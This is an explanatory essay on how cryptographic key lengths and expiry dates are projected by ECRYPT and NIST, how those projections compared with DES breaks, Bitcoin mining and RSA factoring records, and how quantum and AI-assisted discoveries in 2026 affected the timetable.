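An 80-bit key leaves no margin against an agency. An agency that needs a few months to find an 84-bit key can find an 80-bit key sixteen times faster, in roughly a week. Smart and colleagues promise only very short-term protection against agencies at this level, so the "up to 4 years" must refer to weaker attackers, and a protection lifetime means little unless the attacker is specified.

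The key length needed also depends on the number of possible victims. Exhaustive search is the best attack on a good cipher if the attacker wants one particular key. But an attacker who would accept any one of many keys can prepare a huge table in advance, by encrypting messages under random keys, and then look for matches among intercepted messages. If messages are encrypted under 2^43 different keys, this attacker could find one 128-bit key with about 2^84 operations, after 2^85 operations of preparation. Smart and colleagues suggest doubling the key length where this is a concern, which adds little overhead with symmetric ciphers.

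Smart and colleagues' table extends to thirty years and beyond, but they report a general feeling in the network that recommendations for more than about ten years ahead deserve "a rather small confidence level", particularly for public-key systems. Attack methods often improve in steps, as when the number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve, and a trend line cannot show when the next step will come. They still assume that the past trend will continue because they consider this assumption defensible.

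In 2018 the network's successor, ECRYPT-CSA, reduced the list to three levels, which Giry summarises in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*. New systems should not use 80 bits, 128 bits should be secure for at least ten years, and 256 bits for thirty to fifty. A hospital that had to keep records secret until 2040 could have chosen 128-bit keys under the 2012 levels, but would need 256-bit keys under the 2018 ones. Ten years is a minimum, so 128-bit keys may stay secure after 2028, but ECRYPT-CSA no longer promised thirty years.

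### NIST's security strengths

NIST sorts algorithms into five strengths. The first four columns below follow Giry's summary of the 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*. The last column shows the results of applying Smart and colleagues' formula to the same RSA keys.

| NIST strength (bits) | RSA modulus (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) | NIST's period of use | RSA strength by ECRYPT's formula (bits) |
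|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 | 160 | existing data only | 73 |
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 | through 2030 | 103 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 | 2030 and beyond | 125 |
| 192 | 7,680 | 384 | 2030 and beyond | 189 |
| 256 | 15,360 | 512 | 2030 and beyond | 255 |

A designer chooses a security strength and uses only algorithms at least that strong, because an attacker will attack the weakest part of the system. NIST considered 80 bits sufficient until 2010 but no longer allows it for new data. Federal agencies now need at least 112 bits, and the owner of the data decides whether it is sensitive enough to need more.

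NIST and ECRYPT disagree about what the same RSA key is worth. NIST gives a 2,048-bit modulus 112 bits of strength. Smart and colleagues give it 103, which makes it about 500 times easier to break. They start from L, the estimate of the number field sieve's running time that Lenstra and Verheul also used, and convert it into bits:

strength of an n-bit modulus = log2 L[2^n] − 14

The 14 comes from experience with 512-bit moduli, which had proved four to six bits easier to break than DES, with its 56-bit key. Smart and colleagues took the cautious end of that range and subtracted 14 so that the formula gives 50 bits for a 512-bit modulus. Reproducing NIST's strengths with the same formula would require subtracting 5 for a 2,048-bit modulus and 13 for a 15,360-bit one, so the two bodies disagree most about commonly used key sizes and hardly at all about the largest. NIST seems to have matched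 convenient modulus sizes to fixed levels of strength instead of working from a single starting point.

Other estimates differ far more. For 128 bits of strength, the modulus needs only 1,620 bits according to Silverman's cost-based analysis, but 6,000 according to NESSIE, an earlier European project. Smart and colleagues found that NESSIE's keys were too long because of a slightly inaccurate formula.

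ECRYPT and NIST differ by nine bits on the strength of a 2,048-bit key, but their expiry dates for it are consistent. ECRYPT's estimate of 103 bits falls between its 2012 levels for about ten and about twenty years of protection, so the key should last until some time between 2022 and 2032. NIST's date of 2030 is within that range.

### Applying protection and processing old data

NIST describes an algorithm's position with four statuses. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft revision of NIST's guidance on expiry dates, define them as follows:

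- *Acceptable* means that NIST approves the algorithm and key length for use.
- *Deprecated* means that people may still use them, but at some risk, which the owner of the data has to weigh.
- *Disallowed* means that people may no longer use them for the stated purpose.
- *Legacy use* means that people may use them only on data that is already protected, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

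NIST's statuses separate *applying* protection, by encrypting or signing something new, from *processing* already-protected data. When NIST disallows an algorithm for applying protection, it moves processing to "legacy use" status. For example, people covered by the rules may still check old signatures made with a 1,024-bit RSA key, but may not sign new documents with one.

Legacy use lets people read old data without making it any safer. Barker and Roginsky advise that software should treat such data as unprotected by default. A user can reject an old signature, or accept it if reliable logs show that it existed before the algorithm expired. Encrypted data has no equivalent remedy, because an attacker with a copy can break the encryption whether or not the owner opens the file. Barker and Roginsky therefore recommend telling users that confidentiality is lost and replacing exposed secrets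 where possible, which works for a password but not for a medical history.

NIST also limits how long each key may be used, usually to two years or less for encrypting data with a symmetric key. Changing keys reduces how much an attacker gains from breaking one. But a message encrypted on an algorithm's last permitted day must still be protected for as long as it needs to stay secret, so anyone with information that must stay secret for twenty years should stop using the algorithm long before its expiry date.

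### The dates 2030 and 2035

For several years NIST planned to require 128 bits of strength from 1 January 2031. Barker and Roginsky keep that date for block ciphers, such as AES, and for most uses of hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, but they drop it for public-key systems. Algorithms that resist quantum computers will eventually have to replace RSA and elliptic-curve systems, so Barker and Roginsky propose that users move straight to those algorithms instead of lengthening their keys first. Public-key systems with 112 bits of strength would be deprecated after 2030. Barker and Roginsky see no imminent danger to these systems, but write that NIST would require 128 bits if practical attacks appeared.

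NIST settled the rest of the timetable in October 2026 with IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), public-key systems that a quantum computer could break are deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035.

The 2024 draft of that report was more lenient towards long keys. In its table for digital signatures, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduced, the 2030 date applied only to 112-bit strength, and stronger keys had no restriction until 2035. After Moody (2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a subscriber, Mike Gardiner, asked why NIST did not deprecate all of these systems in 2030 or 2033. He found it odd that an algorithm could be acceptable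 a few months before NIST disallowed it. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in the final version, NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030.

A 15,360-bit RSA key, which NIST rates at 256 bits of strength, therefore expires on the same dates as a 2,048-bit key. A longer key no longer delays expiry for these systems, but length still matters for symmetric ciphers. Regenscheid (2026) confirms that NIST will continue to approve symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of strength.

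NIST's dates depend on both how fast users can change their systems and what attackers may be able to do. The 2035 goal comes from a presidential memorandum. According to EconoTimes, the five years between deprecation and disallowance give older technology and lower-risk systems more time to switch. NIST estimates that full adoption of the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years. A June 2026 executive order set earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives these as the end of 2030 for establishing keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. NIST said these deadlines "leave little margin".

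NIST has not yet finished updating its general guides. Barker and Barker (2025) published a draft revision of the *Recommendation for Key Management* in December 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The draft removes the time frames and refers readers to NIST's guidance on expiry dates instead. NIST still listed Barker and Roginsky's revision of that guidance as a draft in April 2026. Until NIST completes the two revisions, the 2020 edition of the *Recommendation* and the 2019 edition of the guidance on expiry dates remain in force.

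### Why the tables need regular revision

Smart and colleagues revised the ECRYPT report every year. NIST published its guidance on expiry dates in 2011 and revised it in 2015 and 2019. Both bodies extrapolate from the best attacks they know of, so a new attack can make their forecasts wrong at any time. Because they revise regularly, a forecast for the next thirty years only has to hold until the next edition, at least for users who can still change their keys.

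Expiry dates can move by years, as happened with triple DES, which encrypts data with DES three times. In 2012, NIST recommended the version with three separate keys through 2030 because it rated that version's strength at 112 bits. By 2020, NIST had moved the end date up from 2030 to 2023, although the rating was still 112 bits. The rating measures only the work needed to find the key, and a cipher can fail in other ways. Triple DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, and Smart and colleagues warn that patterns an attacker might exploit start to appear after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes.

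Mike Ounsworth, replying to Moody's 2024 announcement, objected that NIST had given itself no way to bring its dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. He also pointed out that when rules are written in bits of strength, a great improvement to the number field sieve would weaken every RSA key, and a rule for 112-bit systems would then apply to different keys. The president's executive order of June 2026 did bring dates forward for some systems, but not through a procedure in NIST's plan. NIST can also respond between revisions, as it did on 3 December 2026, five weeks after the final report, with a separate statement on what recent research implies for cryptographic security (NIST, 2026).

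Revising a key-length recommendation does not protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already stored. For data that must stay secret for a very long time, Smart and colleagues suggest encrypting it from the start with several sufficiently different algorithms, so that a break in one does not expose it. The developer of an open-weight model can also revise an inability claim every year, but only to warn people when it no longer holds.

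## How well have the projections held up?

For ciphers, the cost of an attack has fallen at about the projected rate or somewhat more slowly. For RSA, public factoring kept pace with the projections until about 2009 and then fell far behind. Judging by published attacks, people who followed the projections chose longer keys than they needed. An estimate from 1977 made the more dangerous mistake of overstating how hard an attack would be.

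Lenstra and Verheul's table gives the year in which breaking a key should be as hard, for an attacker of that year, as breaking DES was in 1982. It does not predict when someone will break the key. The first public break of DES came in 1997, after a four-month search over the internet that Lenstra and Verheul equate to running 3,500 PCs for that time. If their assumptions are right, public breaks of other keys should also come roughly 15 years after the year in the table.

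### Three machines for breaking DES

Lenstra wrote that the 18-month rule for attack costs agreed reasonably well with the costs of three DES-breaking machines. The table compares the cost of finding one key with each machine with the cost the rule implies, starting from the 1980 design.

| Machine | Price and search time | Cost (dollar-days) | Cost by the 18-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, design | $50 million, 2 days | 100 million | starting point |
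| 1993, design | $1 million, 3.5 hours | 146,000 | 246,000 |
| 1998, built | $130,000, 112 hours | 607,000 | 24,000 |

Breaking DES with the 1993 design would have cost less than the rule predicted by a factor of 1.7, so a key chosen by the rule in 1980 would have been less than one bit too short. With the 1998 machine, the cost was higher than predicted by a factor of 25. The machine's small scale explains part of this gap. The accounting explains another part, since Lenstra notes that the $130,000 included design work, which the 1980 figure leaves out. Measured from 1980, the cost of breaking DES halved every 17 months up to the 1993 design, or every 29 months up to the 1998 machine.

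Engineers built only the last of the three, and estimates for unbuilt machines can be badly wrong. The 1980 figures corrected a 1977 proposal for a $20 million machine that would find a key in 12 hours, which is a tenth of the corrected cost.

### Bitcoin mining as a test of the symmetric forecast

Bitcoin mining gives a more recent measure of what special hardware can do. Miners compete to find an input whose hash, or fingerprint, falls below a target value. They know no shortcut, so they try one input after another on chips that do nothing else, much as an attacker tries keys. In 2025 the world's miners together reached about 10^21 hashes a second. Over a year that makes

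10^21 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 3.2 × 10^28 ≈ 2^95 trials

The 2001 formula gives a key length of 90 bits for 2026. Hardware that tested keys as fast as all Bitcoin miners together compute hashes would find a 90-bit key in about a week, so the forecast may seem several bits too low.

But the miners' hardware is expensive. At $15 for each trillion hashes a second, a round figure for recent machines, the whole network would cost $15 billion, and a week's search would come to about 110 billion dollar-days. Breaking DES in 1982 cost 40 million dollar-days. If attackers' budgets have doubled every ten years since, the equivalent for 2026 is about 840 million. The 90-bit key costs about 130 times that, a margin of seven bits.

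At the same assumed price, the cost of a trial has halved about every 23 months since 1982, so the 18-month rule overestimated how quickly attacks would get cheaper. The comparison is rough because it ignores electricity and because each Bitcoin trial takes more computation than a DES trial, so chips designed to search for keys would probably do better. Doubling or halving the assumed price changes the result by only one bit.

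Blaze and colleagues' recommendation of 90-bit keys until 2016 also looks sound. They assumed an intelligence agency had a budget of $300 million, which would buy 2% of the miners' capacity. With that capacity, the agency would need about a year to find one 90-bit key.

The existing mining chips cannot attack a cipher because they can compute only Bitcoin's hash. But the size of the network is a problem for attacker-budget forecasts based on national income or an agency's budget, because they do not account for hardware that earns back its cost. The network cost $15 billion, fifty times as much as the largest budget on Blaze and colleagues' list, and private companies paid for most of it because mining earned the money back.

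### The factoring records

For RSA, the best public evidence comes from a set of challenge numbers. The company RSA Security published them in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them, according to Scientific American. The contest ended long ago, but people still use the numbers to set factoring records. The third column below is the year for which the 2001 formula gives a modulus as long as the challenge number, with a fractional year if the length falls between two entries.

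| Modulus (bits) | First public factorisation | Year in the 2001 projection | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | August 1999 | 1986.0 | 13 |
| 768 | December 2009 | 1994.7 | 14 |
| 829 | February 2020 | 1996.6 | 23 |
| 862 | 3 September 2026 | 1997.5 | 28 |
| 896 | 19 September 2026 | 1998.5 | 28 |

The first two lags are close to the 15 years for DES, so the method still looked well calibrated in 2009, but after that the lag doubled.

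By the standard formula for the number field sieve, an 896-bit modulus is about 250,000 times harder to factor than a 512-bit one, a difference of 18 bits. Public factoring therefore advanced by 0.66 bits a year between 1999 and 2026, while Lenstra and Verheul had assumed 1.43. The pace was 1.2 bits a year until 2009 and 0.3 after that.

The people who set the records spent more over time, so low spending doesn't explain the lag, and the underlying progress looks even slower. The 1999 factorisation took the equivalent of about 20 years on a single PC. With the same methods, an 896-bit number would have taken 250,000 times as long, or 5 million PC-years. The 2026 factorisation of a number that size took the equivalent of about 30 years on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. One GPU therefore did the work of roughly 170,000 PCs from 1999.

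If the PC cost $1,500 and the GPU $30,000, a dollar of equipment did about 8,000 times as much factoring in 2026 as in 1999. The cost of factoring a given number has therefore halved about every two years, much like the cost of a Bitcoin trial. Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions have it halving every nine months, which implies an improvement by a factor of 2^36, or 69 billion. Cheaper hardware alone should have contributed a factor of 260,000, and better methods the same. The prices are guesses, but no plausible correction to them would explain so large a difference. The formula for the sieve also tends to exaggerate the difference between short and long numbers, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

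Lenstra and Verheul's largest error was expecting methods to keep improving as fast as they had in the previous 25 years. All five records in the table used the number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988, although researchers have refined it since the forecast.

This error did little harm. A company that followed the 2001 table to protect data until 2020 used a 1,881-bit modulus, while the public factoring record in 2020 was 829 bits. Even assuming no better factoring methods after 1999, the calculation gives 1,380 bits. The larger modulus slowed the company's encryption, but nobody is known to have read its data.

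### Two records in sixteen days

Both records of September 2026 came from engineers who used AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs largely on their own. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored RSA-260, a number with 260 digits (862 bits). Lu started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the number field sieve, according to kjfriedo's news item *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, which is based on Lu's own account. Devin agents helped him move the heavy parts of the calculation to GPUs, tune the settings and organise the runs.

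The calculation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000 at market prices. The first stage, choosing polynomials for the sieve, took 643 GPU-days. Sieving took 3,813 GPU-days and produced 13.85 billion *relations*, the data from which the matrix step assembles two squares whose difference is a multiple of the modulus. The matrix had 656 million rows, but solving it took only 467 GPU-days, less than a tenth of the total. Lenstra and Verheul were right not to rely on the matrix step to prevent larger factorisations.

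Lu stressed that he had found no new mathematical attack, but he estimated that his version made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best previous public version. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, better methods take five years to produce a tenfold gain. Some of Lu's gain came from a different type of chip, so not all of it counts as cryptanalytic progress, but all of it lowers the attacker's costs.

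*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reported that factoring RSA-250, the previous record, took about 2,700 core-years in 2020. A core-year is a year's work by one core, and an ordinary computer chip has several cores. RSA-260 should be about 2.6 times harder, or about 7,000 core-years. Lu needed 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 500 cores.

Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number. On his own page, *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) credits the company's AI model, Claude, as his partner in the work. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) summarises a longer version of his account. Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and managed the calculation as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 of them, which ran when the company's regular work left them idle. The calculation finished in ten days and used about 30 GPU-years in total.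 *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the same figures.

Weis concluded that the project had not made the number field sieve meaningfully faster and did not threaten 2,048-bit keys. But he considered 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own data-centre GPUs.

The arithmetic supports him. A 1,024-bit modulus is about 30 times harder to factor than an 896-bit one, so it should take around 900 GPU-years. Weis's 2,048 GPUs would need a little over five months running full-time, and 20,000 GPUs would need 16 days if the matrix step can use that many at once. Starting from Lu's figures instead gives about 1,050 GPU-years and a price of $32 million. An organisation that already owns the GPUs could pay much less, because it could run the job when they would otherwise be idle.

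Other writers had been more guarded. A few days after Lu's record, McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, thought a 1,024-bit factorisation possible for a government or another organisation with many computers. McPherrin had just used a home desktop to factor a 512-bit key belonging to a company that vouched for the identity of websites. The Netscape browser had trusted the key since March 1999, five months before the first public factorisation of a number that size. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that attacks had become cheaper still, so $32 million may already be too high.

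Ordinary computers are still far from factoring a 2,048-bit modulus, as Ivezic (2026) also concluded in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a modulus of that size is 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. At Weis's speed, factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years. If nobody finds a fundamentally better method, public factoring would need another 24 years to close that gap at Lenstra and Verheul's rate, or 53 years at the average rate since 1999.

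Experts still disagree about the strength of RSA keys, even one that has been broken. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, puts an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of strength, while ECRYPT's formula gives 66 or 67, which implies nearly 200 times less work to break it. For a 2,048-bit key, Cook estimates 107 bits, between ECRYPT's 103 and NIST's 112.

### The 2004 rule and the one-dollar factorisation

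Lenstra's 2004 version did worse. It starts from an estimated 400 million dollar-days for factoring a 1,024-bit modulus in 2004 and halves the cost every nine months. By 2026 that makes 29.3 halvings:

400,000,000 / 2^29.3 ≈ 0.6 dollar-days

At the projected cost, a $600 computer would do the job in about a minute and a half. At $30,000 per GPU, 900 GPU-years come to about 10 billion dollar-days, more than 10 billion times the projected cost.

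Part of the error comes from the starting estimate. The figure of 400 million dollar-days was for a special-purpose machine that nobody is known to have built. Factoring the same number on GPUs in 2026 costs 25 times as much as that estimate, despite 22 years of cheaper computing. Either the estimate was far too low, or special-purpose hardware has a huge advantage that nobody has publicly used. Lenstra's dollar-days leave out the one-off cost of designing a machine, which could explain why academic groups never built one.

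The GPU records can't directly refute the 2004 rule, because the rule assumes a different kind of machine. The rule is still very hard to believe. If 1,024-bit keys cost less than a dollar-day to break, even with a large design cost to recover, someone would probably have shown it by now. Yet nobody had published a factorisation of a 1,024-bit RSA modulus by December 2026.

Silverman's forecast matched the public record more closely than Lenstra and Verheul's. In 2000 he expected 1,024-bit keys to last at least another twenty years, and as far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows, they did. But a hospital that needed to protect its records for thirty years would have done better to follow Lenstra and Verheul's forecast. If it had followed Silverman's advice, anyone who copied its encrypted files in 2000 could now break the key for about $32 million, with four years of the protection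 lifetime remaining.

### An estimate that was wrong the other way

Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his August 1977 *Scientific American* column. The column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus, later called RSA-129, and a challenge to decrypt it. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's three inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and the fastest computers of the time.

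In April 1994, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland decrypted the RSA-129 challenge message, 17 years after it was published. They had organised more than 600 volunteers, who contributed time on about 1,600 machines.

Cheaper computers explain only a small part of this. Over 17 years, Lenstra and Verheul's rates for hardware and methods together would have cut the factoring time by a factor of about 7 million, from 40 quadrillion years to 6 billion, and 1,600 machines working together would still have needed about 4 million years. The volunteers took less than a year. They used a version of the quadratic sieve, a method that mathematicians developed after Gardner's column appeared. Even a generous projection would have failed, because the starting estimate was so far from what better mathematics could achieve.

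Forecasters in 2001 had a much firmer starting point than those in 1977, because they could work from a completed factorisation. They had also watched methods improve for 25 years and made a large allowance for further improvement, but progress then slowed. The 1977 estimate had made no allowance for better methods, just before a run of them. Overestimating progress is a much less serious mistake, since it only makes keys longer than they need to be.

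The RSA-129 result also fits the later pattern. The 2001 formula assigns a modulus of that size to 1982, 12 years before the volunteers broke it. The lag stayed between 12 and 14 years from 1994 to 2009, which is good agreement for a model with so few inputs. Over that period, a user could have relied on it to within a couple of years. Its later errors were much larger, but on the cautious side.

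### What public records leave out

A public factoring record shows what someone was willing to attempt and publish. The record stood for six and a half years after February 2020, then was broken twice in sixteen days without any new mathematics. This happened because two engineers had spare GPUs and AI agents to do the tedious work of adapting the software. An organisation with enough skilled programmers could have done the same work earlier and kept it secret.

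By a rough calculation, if factoring a 1,024-bit modulus cost $32 million in 2026 and the cost had been halving every two years, it would have cost about $300 million in 2020. The intelligence agency in Blaze and colleagues' list has that budget, so it could have broken a 1,024-bit key with general-purpose hardware about 18 years after the 2002 date in Lenstra and Verheul's table. If the special-purpose machine designed in 2003 would have worked as its designers estimated, the same agency could have afforded one almost immediately, and the table would have been nearly right. Published factorisations are not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

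## What happens when a new kind of attack appears?

All of these projections assume that attacks get cheaper at a steady rate. But sometimes a mathematician finds a shortcut or an engineer builds a new type of machine, and the cost of an attack drops by a large factor at once. A doubling time gives only an average pace, so it can't be used to predict when the next such drop will come or how big it will be.

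At Lenstra and Verheul's default rate, better methods make factoring about 1,000 times easier in 15 years. If someone discovers the whole improvement in the first year, a key chosen to last 15 years has enough allowance, but a key chosen to last two years has an allowance of little more than one bit, so it is almost nine bits too weak. If the discovery comes in the fifteenth year instead, the average rate is the same and neither key fails. A ten-bit security margin would have covered both cases, but a designer can't know in advance that ten bits will be enough.

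### Collapses and smaller jumps

Lenstra and Verheul acknowledged that "a single bright idea" could defeat their approach, and gave two examples. One is knapsack encryption, a type of public-key system that was popular around 1980. The public key is a list of numbers. The sender adds up the numbers that correspond to the 1s in the message and sends the total. Working out which numbers went into a total is very hard in general, but the recipient's list has a hidden structure that makes it easy for anyone who knows it. In 1982 Adi Shamir showed how to recover that structure from the public list in the original system, and most of its variants were broken within a few years. Using longer lists didn't help, because it made the attack only slightly harder.

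In the other example, from the late 1990s, three groups of researchers independently found an easy attack on elliptic-curve systems that used one special class of curves, those of trace one. Users could keep using elliptic-curve cryptography as long as they avoided those curves.

Lenstra and Verheul limited their method to systems that experts thought unlikely to collapse under a new attack. They observed that gradually increasing key lengths had been enough to deal with new attacks on those systems. The formulas therefore depend on expert judgement and provide no way to check it. A designer who trusted knapsack encryption in 1980 could have calculated a key length for it with the same method, and the result would have been worthless.

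The number field sieve brought a more moderate jump. Its thousandfold speedup over the quadratic sieve reduced the strength of a 1,024-bit modulus by ten bits. A user could recover that strength by lengthening the modulus to about 1,320 bits, according to Smart and colleagues' formula.

The size of this jump depends on the key's length. According to the standard running-time formulas for the two methods, which are only rough guides, the number field sieve is about four times faster for a 512-bit modulus and several hundred million times faster for a 2,048-bit one. The very long keys that people had chosen for extra safety therefore lost the most strength, though they were still safer than shorter keys.

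The jump also took years to affect real keys. At first the number field sieve worked only on numbers of a special form, such as 2^512 + 1, which a team factored in 1990. No one used it to factor a 512-bit RSA modulus until 1999, eleven years after its invention. Users had time to respond, and Lenstra and Verheul could treat the jump as part of a long trend.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, which computes with *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. Like the sieves, Shor's algorithm produces two squares whose difference is a multiple of the modulus, but it finds them by measuring the length of a repeating pattern.

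When successive powers of 2 are divided by 4,891, the product of 67 and 73, the remainders repeat every 198 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2^99 leaves a remainder of 1,607, so 1,607² − 1 is a multiple of 4,891. It equals 1,606 × 1,608, where 1,606 is a multiple of 73 and 1,608 is a multiple of 67. An ordinary computer can extract these shared factors almost instantly. If the cycle has an odd length or yields no useful factor, the attacker tries powers of a different number.

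No known method on an ordinary computer can measure the cycle for a real RSA modulus, because the cycle is far too long. A quantum computer could measure it with work that grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length. Doubling a modulus from 1,024 to 2,048 bits would therefore make the quantum attack only about eight times harder, adding three bits of strength. Against the number field sieve, the same doubling adds 30 bits by ECRYPT's formula, a factor of a billion. Even a 15,360-bit modulus would take a quantum computer only about 420 times as much work as a 2,048-bit one, so it makes sense that NIST retires both on the same dates.

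Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve systems. Symmetric ciphers are much less affected, because the best known general quantum attack reduces a search of 2^n keys to about 2^(n/2) steps, and doubling the key length cancels that reduction.

Lenstra and Verheul knew in 2001 that a large enough quantum computer would break every public-key system in their tables. They left this out of their calculations because it was unclear whether anyone could build one. Smart and colleagues discuss quantum computing in their 2012 report but derive their RSA key lengths from the number field sieve alone. An RSA key length from either study is therefore valid only if no such machine appears during the protection lifetime.

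### Falling estimates of the machine required

Qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer needs many physical qubits to store and process each reliable one. In 2012, Fowler and colleagues estimated in *Surface codes* that factoring a number of about 2,000 bits would take roughly a billion physical qubits and a day of computing. In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits and eight hours for a 2,048-bit number. In 2025, Gidney reduced it again, to under one million qubits and less than a week.

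The 2019 and 2025 estimates assume the same hardware, in which about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so all of the reduction came from better methods. Gidney used arithmetic that needs fewer reliable qubits at once, stored idle qubits more densely, and found a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that some operations consume.

Gidney's attack uses about as much machine time as the earlier one. The earlier attack needs 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 6.7 million qubit-days, and Gidney's needs a million qubits for a week, or 7 million qubit-days. The two might therefore cost about the same in Lenstra's dollar-days. But the smaller machine would be far easier to build, so Gidney's attack could become possible years earlier, and multiplying equipment by time doesn't account for this.

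In 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by Webster and colleagues, put the requirement below 100,000 qubits. Its design uses a more compact form of error correction that needs links between distant qubits, which makes each qubit harder to connect. The tenfold reduction from Gidney's estimate therefore depends on different hardware, unlike his twentyfold reduction from the 2019 estimate.

From 2012 to 2025, the estimated number of qubits required for the attack fell a thousandfold, halving about every 16 months. To predict when the attack will become possible, a forecaster would have to project both this decline and the size of the largest quantum computer that engineers can build. No publicly known machine is close to even the lowest of these estimates.

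Factoring records would not give much warning either. By ECRYPT's formula, a 2,048-bit modulus is 53 bits stronger than a 512-bit one against the number field sieve, so decades can pass between the two breaks. With Shor's algorithm, factoring the larger modulus takes only about 64 times as much work as factoring the smaller one. The first team to factor a 512-bit modulus on a quantum computer might need a machine only a few times larger to threaten the keys in everyday use.

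### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test for whether users have time to respond to a jump. It compares three periods:

x + y > z

- *x* is the number of years for which the data must stay secret, or its protection lifetime.
- *y* is the number of years it will take to replace the vulnerable system.
- *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break it.

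If x + y is greater than z, an attacker who records the traffic will be able to read some of it while it is still sensitive.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a hospital has records that must stay secret for 20 years, needs eight years to replace its encryption, and expects an attack that breaks the current encryption to arrive in 15 years. The hospital will use the old system until 2034, and attackers will be able to break it from 2041. Anything encrypted before 2021 will no longer need to be secret by then, but 13 years of records (20 + 8 − 15), from 2021 to 2034, will still be sensitive. A faster migration can protect some of these, but not the five years of records sent between 2021 and 2026, because the 20 years of secrecy they need is longer than the 15 years until the attack.

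Of the three numbers, *z* is the hardest to estimate. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break 2,048-bit RSA with a quantum computer by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Probabilities like these describe a jump better than a doubling time does, because they allow for the attack arriving early. A hospital that could accept at most a one-in-seven chance of exposure would have had to set *z* at 11 years in 2015, even if it thought a much later date was more likely.

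Choosing replacement algorithms also adds years to a migration. According to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a guide from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, NIST began choosing them in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Those eight years came before the 10 to 20 years that NIST expects full adoption to take.

### The discoveries of late 2026

AI systems became another source of jumps in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production.

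In November, Kovacs reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents had made 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack, but NIST had already stopped allowing keys of that size for new data. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's classified systems, disclosed in a joint statement with two other US bodies that American AI companies had made more serious discoveries, affecting some cryptography currently in use. The three bodies judged that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

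On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have been there from the start. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which depend on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

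Both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum algorithms from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. A hurried migration is expensive, so this is strong evidence that they take the findings seriously.

The NSA told operators of classified systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration and, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the NCSC had learned of it from the US through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not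 say whether it involved quantum computers.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about what the companies found, none of which is official. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, a NIST-approved curve of that kind. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both RSA and elliptic curves.

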